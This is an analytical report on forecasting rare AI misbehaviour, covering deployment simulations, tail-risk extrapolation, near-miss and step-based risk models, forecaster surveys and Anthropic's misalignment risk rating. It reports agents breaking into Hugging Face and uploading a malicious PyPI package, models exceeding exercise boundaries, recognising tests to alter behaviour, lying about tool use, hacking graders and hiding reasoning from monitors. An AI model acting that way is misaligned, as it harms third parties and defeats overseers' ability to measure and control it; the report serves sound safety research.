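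A forecast that repeats the last model's rates is hard to beat when most rates barely move, but it can never predict a change. The simulation clearly forecast that lying about tools would triple. It also wrongly forecast that calculator hacking would fall by more than four-fifths, when in fact it tripled.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast could be wrong because the simulated environment differed from the real one, or because users' requests changed after release. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running a further simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered requests from its own real conversations. An invented example shows how the comparison works:

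- GPT-5.4 misbehaves in 15 of 100,000 simulated replies to GPT-5.2's users. This is the forecast.
- It misbehaves in 10 of 100,000 simulated replies to its own users.
- It misbehaves in 30 of 100,000 real replies to its own users.

The first two rates share a model and environment, so the 1.5-fold gap between them comes from the change in requests. The last two share a model and kind of request, so the threefold gap between them comes from the environment. The two errors partly cancel here, so the forecast is half the real rate.

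In the actual data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment alone made the forecast for calculator hacking at least eight times too low. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this.

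Changes in users' requests mattered less but weren't negligible. For the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during that time, so requests were not the only possible cause. Conversations from different months are clearly not fully exchangeable, and the researchers suggest sampling from the most recent ones.

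A developer could also correct for a faulty environment by multiplying the last model's observed rate by the simulated change, much as weather services correct a biased model. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1, a factor of 1.76. Multiplying GPT-5.2's observed rate by that factor gives a forecast of 31, closer to the actual 39 than the original forecast of 25. Across the nine disallowed-content categories with published figures, the geometric mean error is a factor of about 1.4 with this correction, 1.5 for the original forecasts and 1.6 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The improvement is small, and the correction was calculated after the actual rates were known, but it needs only data available before release.

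In July 2026, OpenAI forecast changes for GPT-5.6 Sol by comparing one simulation with another. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and misrepresentation of finished work to fall by about 30%. It treated a change as significant if the p-value was below 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories. With 20 categories, up to two could be expected to pass that test by chance.

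The record of checked forecasts has a gap, however. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included forecasts for that model and warned that they were experimental and sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI later said it could not fairly check them because it had changed the simulation too much. Improving a method shouldn't stop anyone from scoring its old forecasts. OpenAI could keep each version of its graders and run them once more after release. It could then run the improved simulation on earlier releases to see how well it would have predicted their misbehaviour rates.

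### Misbehaviour that nobody was tracking

A forecast for 20 known categories of misaligned behaviour doesn't cover new ones, so the study's third hypothesis was that no new kind would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies.

The threshold follows from the sample size. At a rate of 0.00286%, a sample of 700,000 replies should contain 20 cases, and the chance of getting fewer than 10 is about 0.5%. The researchers assumed there were at most 10 new kinds of misbehaviour, so the chance that any of them reached this rate but appeared fewer than 10 times was at most 5%. They also assumed their audit would find every kind that appeared at least 10 times.

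The audit of real conversations found nothing new, as the hypothesis predicted. How strongly this supports the hypothesis depends on the assumption that the audit misses nothing, and there is little evidence for that. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. But that was an easy case, because the paper also reports that calculator hacking was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in any of the models studied.

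OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so even a perfect audit would not rule out serious harm below that rate. If a model did something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million would have only about a 10% chance of including a single case. Estimating such rates requires extrapolation, or samples weighted towards dangerous requests.

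### A version that outsiders can run

Outside researchers cannot access OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

Forecasts based on WildChat were worse but still informative. Williams and colleagues report that they were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The method worked surprisingly well given that the conversations were two to three years old and about two-thirds of those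 sampled contained no more than two user messages.

Most outsiders also can't see a model's private reasoning, which the grader uses to judge whether the model is being deceptive. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

With this method, a university group could compare models from competing companies on the same requests. Sheahan and Carroll did so for 15 models from four developers, using an OpenAI model as the judge, which they acknowledge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so the check doesn't rule out that bias.

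Outsiders cannot score their own forecasts, because only OpenAI can measure how often its models misbehave in real use. But outsiders could register forecasts before a release and ask OpenAI to publish the observed rates and sample sizes afterwards. They would still have to trust OpenAI's count, but OpenAI would no longer be the only one making predictions.

### Long tasks by coding agents

The WildChat forecasts were least accurate for agent-related behaviour, such as lying about tools, with errors about 37 times as large as in other categories. Agents are hard to simulate even with private data. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, and each result depends on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer is trying to predict.

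Williams and colleagues had a second AI model simulate the results of the agent's actions. They gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past results and read-only access to network services. They showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated records. The judge picked the simulated record as the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these aids and in 49.5% when it had all of them, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect simulation.

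OpenAI uses these simulations to forecast how its agents will behave inside the company. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. It reports that later monitoring of real internal use showed increases of similar size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the next model, Astra, with Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for such actions and Sol received 73. If the flags are independent, the true reduction is probably between 30% and 70%.

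Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of such actions is about 1 in 18,000 tasks, assuming the monitor misses none. A company that runs millions of tasks a year would need a far lower bound.

The simulations also replay only the last stage of each task. Everything before it comes from the original record, so they can't show whether the new model would have acted differently hours earlier. Ordinary coding tasks also don't represent all of a company's work, and they provide little evidence of how a model behaves in cyber tests. OpenAI published its forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, the day after agents in its cyber tests had reached the internet on their way to breaking into Hugging Face.

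### Models that recognise a test

A forecast based on a test assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test, but models can often tell when they are being tested. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, the model labelled as tests nearly 100% of those from traditional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. This is a strong argument for simulating ordinary chats, because any change in GPT-5.2's behaviour when it recognises a test is unlikely to affect the simulated ones.

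The advantage is smaller for agents. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. To check whether this explained Astra's better behaviour, OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check misses cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did.

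When a model recognises some simulated tasks as tests, the resulting error in the forecast depends on which tasks it recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 real tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it recognises a random 10% of simulated tasks, the forecast will be 0.9 in 1,000, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recognises 90% of the tasks that offer a real opportunity to misbehave, the forecast will be 0.1 in 1,000, ten times too low, even though its overall recognition rate could still be 10%.

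Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra recognised tests so often and the testing lasted only three days.

A forecast can also be too high because the model recognises that it is being tested. In simulated hacking exercises run by AISI, Astra attacked systems outside the exercise in some runs, and it often considered in its reasoning whether the environment was a simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, those runs overstate the danger to real systems. But a model can reach that conclusion wrongly, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it took the real internet for a simulation. AISI is running further experiments to measure how much this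 belief affects Astra's behaviour.

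## From frequent small failures to rare severe ones

OpenAI's simulated conversations can't measure misbehaviour much rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to learn from. Analysts have instead extended the trend in a model's worst responses, studied near misses, multiplied the probabilities of the steps leading to a disaster, or asked forecasters who have done well on other questions.

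### Extending the trend in the worst responses

A query that gets a harmless answer today may get a harmful one tomorrow, because a model picks its words partly at random. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries where this probability is highest. Their method forecasts how high it will go:

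1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). A higher score means a higher risk.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate *S*, the share of all queries that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *aψ* + *b*. The slope *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n*, which gives the score that one query in *n* exceeds:

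*ψ*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

Converting this score back with *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)) gives the forecast for the worst of *n* queries. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. The method assumes the Gumbel pattern, for which the line is approximately straight at high scores.

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. A line through those two points has *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −19.5, and gives these forecasts:

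| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.22% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a test of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, which went down to 100 queries, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

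The remaining 28% of forecasts, which missed by more than a factor of ten, were often very poor. The average error across all test sizes was 1.7 powers of ten, so these forecasts must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in percentage points. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for another method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

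The models were Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all released in 2024, and the base versions of the first two. In most of the tests, the "behaviour" was one fixed sentence of harmful instructions. The probability of that sentence is quick to compute, but it doesn't include other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled full answers instead, and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

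Low probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous. The team also used 1,000 test queries to forecast this combined risk, and its forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten.

### Queries that the test never contained

The method's main weakness is that the test may not include the most dangerous kind of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that usually works. A test of 900 queries has a 91% chance of containing no such query, in which case its ten highest scores would not reveal the trick. A deployment of 90,000 queries would contain about nine of them.

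Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran a less favourable test on eleven open-weight models in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used real prompts that moderation software had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, it was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model.

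These results don't contradict the 86% figure, because the forecasts used only 44 test prompts and the factors describe each model's worst case. The errors also vary in direction. Using 5,000 test prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts were too high on average for four of five other scores, including reply length. A developer therefore can't correct the method with a standard safety margin.

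One proposal is instead to train the model so that its worst scores lie closer to the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But a model could learn to lower its score without becoming safer, so the proposal recommends checking the model afterwards with measurements not used in training.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the fixed-sentence problem by altering a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correcting for the change. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than questioning the original model, but it requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders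 don't have for the leading commercial models.

Their results also show how sensitive elicitation probabilities are to wording. For one offensive request to the open model Phi-4, rewording raised the estimate from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. They then used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case in the other 70%, with good results. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts versions of the same 309 requests in both groups and the second group was little more than twice the size of the first.

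Forecasting harmful answers over repeated attempts at the same request requires a different method. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 1% of requests on the first attempt. In the first model, every request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each attempt, so after 100 attempts at each request, about 63% of requests will have gotten at least one. In the second, 1% of requests always get a harmful answer and the rest never do, so the figure stays at 1%. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit a distribution that lets the chance vary between requests, which gives better predictions from limited data.

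In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages. They keep the prompts with the most extreme responses, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If three rounds each keep the top 10%, and 30% of the final set pass the threshold for severe behaviour, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. They applied this method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate how often prompts led to extremely long replies. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use, because the prompts came from a mathematical formula rather than from users. The results are better suited to comparing models.

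All of these methods predict what a model will output. A catastrophe also depends on what people and other systems do with the output, which extrapolating the trend does not predict.

### Weighing near misses

Nuclear regulators learn about accidents that haven't happened by studying events that could have led to one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. The programme's main aim was to estimate the risk from all operating plants together, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

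A precursor is an event that would probably have damaged a reactor's core if certain other things had also gone wrong. Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) match the event's failures to the accident sequences in a risk model and calculate the probability that the event would have ended in core damage. An event counts as a precursor if this conditional probability is at least 1 in a million, and the NRC calls it "significant" if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

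In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled much of its safety equipment, and workers kept the reactor cool with improvised repairs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the NRC later estimated a 39% chance that another fire disabling as much equipment would damage the core. A simple count of core-damage accidents would leave out the Browns Ferry fire because the core was not damaged.

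Most events matter much less. US nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Staff screened out 141 of them and analysed the other 24 as potential precursors (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

The same method could work for AI. Suppose a company's agents have 47 near misses in a year:

| Near miss | Number | Chance that each would have become a serious accident | Expected accidents |
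|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches the internet and a monitor stops it | 40 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0004 |
| An agent finds an administrator's password but doesn't use it | 6 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.003 |
| An agent starts deleting a hospital's records and an engineer happens to notice | 1 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |

The last probability is based on a 50% chance that the engineer would have noticed nothing and a 20% chance that the backups would then have failed. The final column adds up to about 0.103 expected accidents a year, and the hospital event accounts for 97% of that total. If the company had 80 minor internet escapes the next year and no other near misses, its near misses would rise by 70% while its expected accidents fell by more than 99%.

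But the total is very uncertain. With only one hospital event, the 95% interval for the underlying yearly number of such events is 0.025 to 5.6. Even if the 1 in 10 is exactly right, these events could contribute anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.56 accidents a year. The total also omits any serious accidents that would not begin with one of the listed near misses.

Safeguards can also be out of service when nothing tests them. The NRC handles these cases by calculating how much the probability of core damage rose while the equipment was unavailable. A developer could do the same for the eleven months when Anthropic's biology filters were not running on its contractors' platforms. Suppose, using invented figures, that there was a 2% chance per year that a contractor would seriously try to misuse a model, and that working filters would have stopped 95% of attempts. The chance of an unstopped attempt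 in those months was then 1.8%, compared with 0.09% if the filters had been working. This calculation counts the gap as a risk even if nobody exploited it.

The method depends on conditional probabilities that are much harder to estimate for AI than for reactors. Nuclear engineers have long records of how often pumps and generators fail, but nobody has a comparable record of how often engineers overlook an agent's mistakes. The estimates also depend on what the agent was trying to do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for test answers, so they had little reason to cause wider damage. A model with hostile aims might have carried on. An analyst who is unsure about the model's aims could therefore defend estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000.

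Even the NRC's figures are hard to check against accidents. One NRC review counted 138 precursors in ten years and dated the last significant one to 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. If each of the 138 had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming an accident, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.14, with an 87% chance of none.

Near misses are better for checking whether a risk model includes the right scenarios, which is another aim of the NRC's programme. If an agent comes close to causing harm by a route missing from the developer's safety argument, the argument is incomplete. The developer can learn this from one event, without estimating how likely it was to end in harm.

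### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

A third approach is to split a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a version developed at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, and tested mainly on cyberattacks. The expected damage per year is:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that every step succeeds × damage per success

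Experts estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI, then estimate how each would change if a model reached a given score on a relevant benchmark. They give ranges as well as best guesses, and a computer draws thousands of random values from the ranges to produce a distribution of total damage.

Suppose 50 groups each attempt four attacks a year. An attack has three steps, with success probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, and a successful attack causes $20 million of damage. On average, the groups would succeed twice a year and cause $40 million of damage. If AI raises the three probabilities to 70%, 30% and 20%, the expected damage more than quadruples to $168 million, even though no single step becomes more than twice as likely to succeed.

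Multiplying in this way is correct only if each probability accounts for the earlier steps. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, write that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. The effect can be very large. Suppose a catastrophe requires several safeguards to fail, and each fails in 10% of cases on average. In 5% of cases, the security team is badly overstretched and each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing. In the other 95%, each must have about a 5.8% chance of failing to keep the average at 10%.

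| Safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 4.4% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 37 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.3% | 330 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.0% | 3,000 |

If the safeguards fail independently, each extra one cuts the risk tenfold. But with the shared cause, a fifth safeguard hardly helps, because almost all the risk comes from the 5% of cases in which the team is overstretched. Testing the safeguards separately would not reveal this, since each one fails 10% of the time either way.

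Testing all three safeguards together would show whether their failures are dependent. In 1,000 realistic exercises, the expected number of complete failures is one if the safeguards fail independently and 37 if their failures have the shared cause. A developer can therefore measure dependence in frequent, harmless exercises, provided that they include the conditions that cause trouble, such as times when the team is not fully staffed.

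The people making the estimates can also make the errors dependent. Suppose each of four estimates could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 9. If the same optimistic expert made all four estimates, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables affect one another, with a probability for each variable given its causes. In the example above, "overstretched team" would be a variable with an arrow to each safeguard, and the network would give 3.7% for three safeguards. But a network includes only the causes that someone thought to draw. It also needs more estimates than a simple product, and many of them will have no data behind them.

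Leaving out a whole route to catastrophe also makes the total too low. The total can be too high if experts overstate how likely each step is, or assume that attackers won't face obstacles missing from the model.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little data on harm from AI to validate such models properly. They mention biological weapons as a partial exception, because the lack of recent attacks puts an upper bound on the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, still lists validation among the open questions. For now, the models are most useful for showing which step matters most and where two experts disagree, and their totals are much less trustworthy.

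### Asking forecasters with good records

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). In its May and June 2026 survey, the experts gave a 0.3% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

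The estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 if progress is slow up to 2030, and 5% if it is rapid. For 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that every week each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with its reasons. The first published figures were the medians of forecasts by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

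| Period | AI models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Next 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The experts and the models answered similar but not identical questions. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Any agreement between models and experts is weak confirmation, since the models can find the experts' published estimates online.

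Waiting until 2030 will hardly help show which estimate is right. If no catastrophe happens by then, the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' 0.3% over the models' 0.47% will be only 1.002.

Whether to take these numbers seriously therefore depends on the forecasters' other work. The institute reports that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. This is good evidence about similar questions but much weaker evidence about catastrophes. The Brier score barely separates 1% from 0.1%, so two forecasters could tie on a benchmark that uses it even if their probabilities for a catastrophe differ tenfold.

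Forecasting skill can also decline as events become rarer, as it did for the Met Office's rainfall forecasts. People who forecast ordinary events learn from frequent feedback, which nobody gets on catastrophes.

A better test would use events that are rare but still happen, such as a day-long failure of a particular cloud service in a given month. If the true probability of such events is 1%, it would take about 210 independent questions, on average, for the evidence to favour a forecaster who says 1% over one who says 0.1% by 20 to 1. If the true probability is 0.1% and the forecasters say 0.1% and 0.01%, it would take about 2,100. Few people would answer that many questions carefully, but AI models could do so every week. A model that passed would have shown that it can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 for kinds of events that have happened before, though an unprecedented catastrophe would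 still be harder to forecast.

Forecasts of less severe harm can also be tested. The institute's panel forecast a smaller AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups gave even odds that the event, if it happens, would come by 2035. Together, these forecasts imply a roughly one in three chance that it happens within nine years. The dashboard covers several levels of harm, so analysts could check whether forecasts are reliable at the lower levels and whether errors grow as the harm gets worse.

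Conditional forecasts can allow part of a claim to be checked sooner. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast of 46 biology and biosecurity experts was a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. This rose to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Anyone can check whether a model has passed the test, but the fivefold increase in risk is much harder to check, because it would take about 250 years without an epidemic to favour 0.3% over 1.5% by 20 to 1.

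### What each method can be checked against

| Method | What evaluators can check within a few years | What they would still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the worst responses | Forecasts for a much larger set of queries, or for real use | Real use contains no dangerous kind of query that the test lacked |
| Weighing near misses | How often each near miss occurs, and how often safeguards fail in exercises | The remaining safeguards would have held as often as the analyst thinks |
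| Multiplying steps | The rate of each step, and whether safeguards fail together in exercises | The model includes every important route and shared cause |
| Asking forecasters | Accuracy on rarer and more harmful events than the usual questions | Accuracy continues to hold for unprecedented events |

Extrapolating from the worst responses can be tested most directly, because researchers can hide 99% of their queries, make a forecast from the rest, and compare it with the hidden results. It also covers the smallest part of the path to a catastrophe. Forecasters can estimate the probability of the whole path, but their estimates are the hardest to check.

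A failed check is more informative than a passed one. If a developer's risk model predicts five cyber intrusions a year and 50 occur, its estimate for a catastrophe that begins with an intrusion is probably too low as well. If five occur, the result supports only the model's estimate for the first step towards that catastrophe. Agreement between two methods is also weaker evidence if the same few experts supplied the step probabilities, the weights for near misses and the overall forecast.

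## Anthropic's change of rating after the 2026 incidents

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that Anthropic attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". In the preceding weeks, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its models. But Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

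The table shows how the rating has changed since Bowman and colleagues published the first one.

| Published | Main models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

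The rating stayed at "very low" in April, even though the models had become much more capable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as equal to several release cycles of progress.

Anthropic also narrowed its definition of the risk. In February, it included harm from innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but in August it left out honest mistakes and sloppy code. A narrower definition should lower the risk, so the rise from "very low" to "low" may understate how much Anthropic's view had shifted.

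### The argument premise by premise

Anthropic defines misalignment as a computation inside a model that could affect its output and that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Pervasive misalignment occurs across a broad range of inputs, so training and tests would probably reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment occurs only in circumstances so narrow that tests could miss it. Misalignment is "known" if the company has reason to think it exists.

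Anthropic defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm that nobody prevents. For misalignment that arises by accident and does harm by one of eight listed routes, it adds up three terms, one for each kind of misalignment in the table. Each term is:

probability that the misalignment is present × expected harm if present × share of the harm not prevented

| Kind of misalignment | Presence and harm | Prevention of catastrophic harm |
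|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to be present in a severe form | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm from severe forms is low | Likely |

Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, so the probability of known misalignment is high. It considers the expected harm low because the models seemed to be trying to complete their tasks rather than pursuing their own aims.

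Anthropic gives four reasons to think its new models have no unknown pervasive misalignment. Earlier models with similar training showed none. When researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the misbehaviour was obvious. The new models' training seemed unlikely to have produced such misalignment, and the company didn't find any in its alignment assessment.

Anthropic concludes from two of these reasons that such misalignment is "unlikely", from the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely", and from all four together that it is "very unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. For example, if each piece is three times as probable when the model is sound as when it is misaligned, a reader who started at even odds would put the chance of misalignment at 1.2% after considering all four. If all four reasons depended on the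 same assumption, they might be little stronger than one alone, and the chance would be close to 25%.

The case against context-dependent misalignment is similar but weaker, because tests have fewer chances to trigger it. Anthropic therefore also argues that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough to do so.

The argument for prevention is that a model would probably need several attempts to do serious harm, and that monitors would catch at least one of them. If a model makes ten attempts, five of them in places that Anthropic monitors, and the monitor catches 50% of attempts there, the chance of catching at least one is 97%. If the monitor catches only 1%, the chance falls to 5%. A drop that large in the monitor's catch rate is possible, since the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning flagged about 1% of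 its actions instead of about 50%.

Two further premises cover what the three terms leave out. The first is that the list of eight routes to harm, which include planting flaws in code and a model copying itself out of the company, is sufficient. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic chose these routes and then explained how it had dealt with each, so its success is little evidence about dangers it didn't foresee. The second is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". Mowshowitz points out that the overall rating then can't be below "low", because the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. So Anthropic's argument could support "very low" only for accidental misalignment.

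### When finding nothing is evidence

Much of this argument is that Anthropic looked for scheming (a model secretly working towards aims its developer would reject) and found none. That is evidence against scheming only if the search would probably have found it. Anthropic therefore starts from the premise that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's tests and monitoring. It accepts that many of its other claims would fail without this premise.

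A likelihood ratio shows how much the argument depends on this premise. Suppose the search always clears a sound model. It also clears 5% of misaligned models that can't hide their misalignment and 95% of those that can. If *h* is the chance that a misaligned model can hide, the likelihood ratio in favour of a sound model after a clean search is:

1 / [0.95 × *h* + 0.05 × (1 − *h*)]

The table applies this to a reader who began with a 10% belief that the model was severely misaligned. All the figures are invented.

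| Chance that a misaligned model can hide | Likelihood ratio from a clean search | Belief in misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 17 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 7.1 | 1.5% |
| 30% | 3.1 | 3.4% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 5.3% |
| 100% | 1.05 | 9.5% |

More searching can't fully make up for doubt about whether a model can hide. If a model that can hide always succeeds, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/*h*, however many clean searches Anthropic completes. With a 10% chance of hiding, the limit is 10, and the reader's belief can't fall below about 1.1%.

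The relevant figure is the chance that a *misaligned* model can hide, which may be higher than the chance for models in general. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that a model's ability to recognise tests could weaken the alignment assessment quite a bit in any case, and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned.

Anthropic supports its premise with tests in which models did badly at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. But a model with strong covert capabilities might do badly on purpose, so these tests are least informative about the most worrying models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

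Better evidence could come from models that researchers have trained to hide misalignment. If auditors caught 18 of 20 such models without knowing in advance which they were, the estimate of *h* would be 10%, with a 95% interval of 1% to 32%. Misalignment that arose by accident might still be easier or harder to find.

### What the incidents changed

The incidents affected some premises more than others. In the most worrying of Anthropic's four cases, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where most programmers get Python code. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

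The evidence on motives mostly supports Anthropic's premise that known misalignment comes from trying too hard to finish a task, although the harm was greater than before. In its September analysis, Anthropic reported that the models never tried to hide evidence and never pursued anything beyond their exercises. It called their behaviour reckless and their reasoning biased, and said it had seen milder forms of both before.

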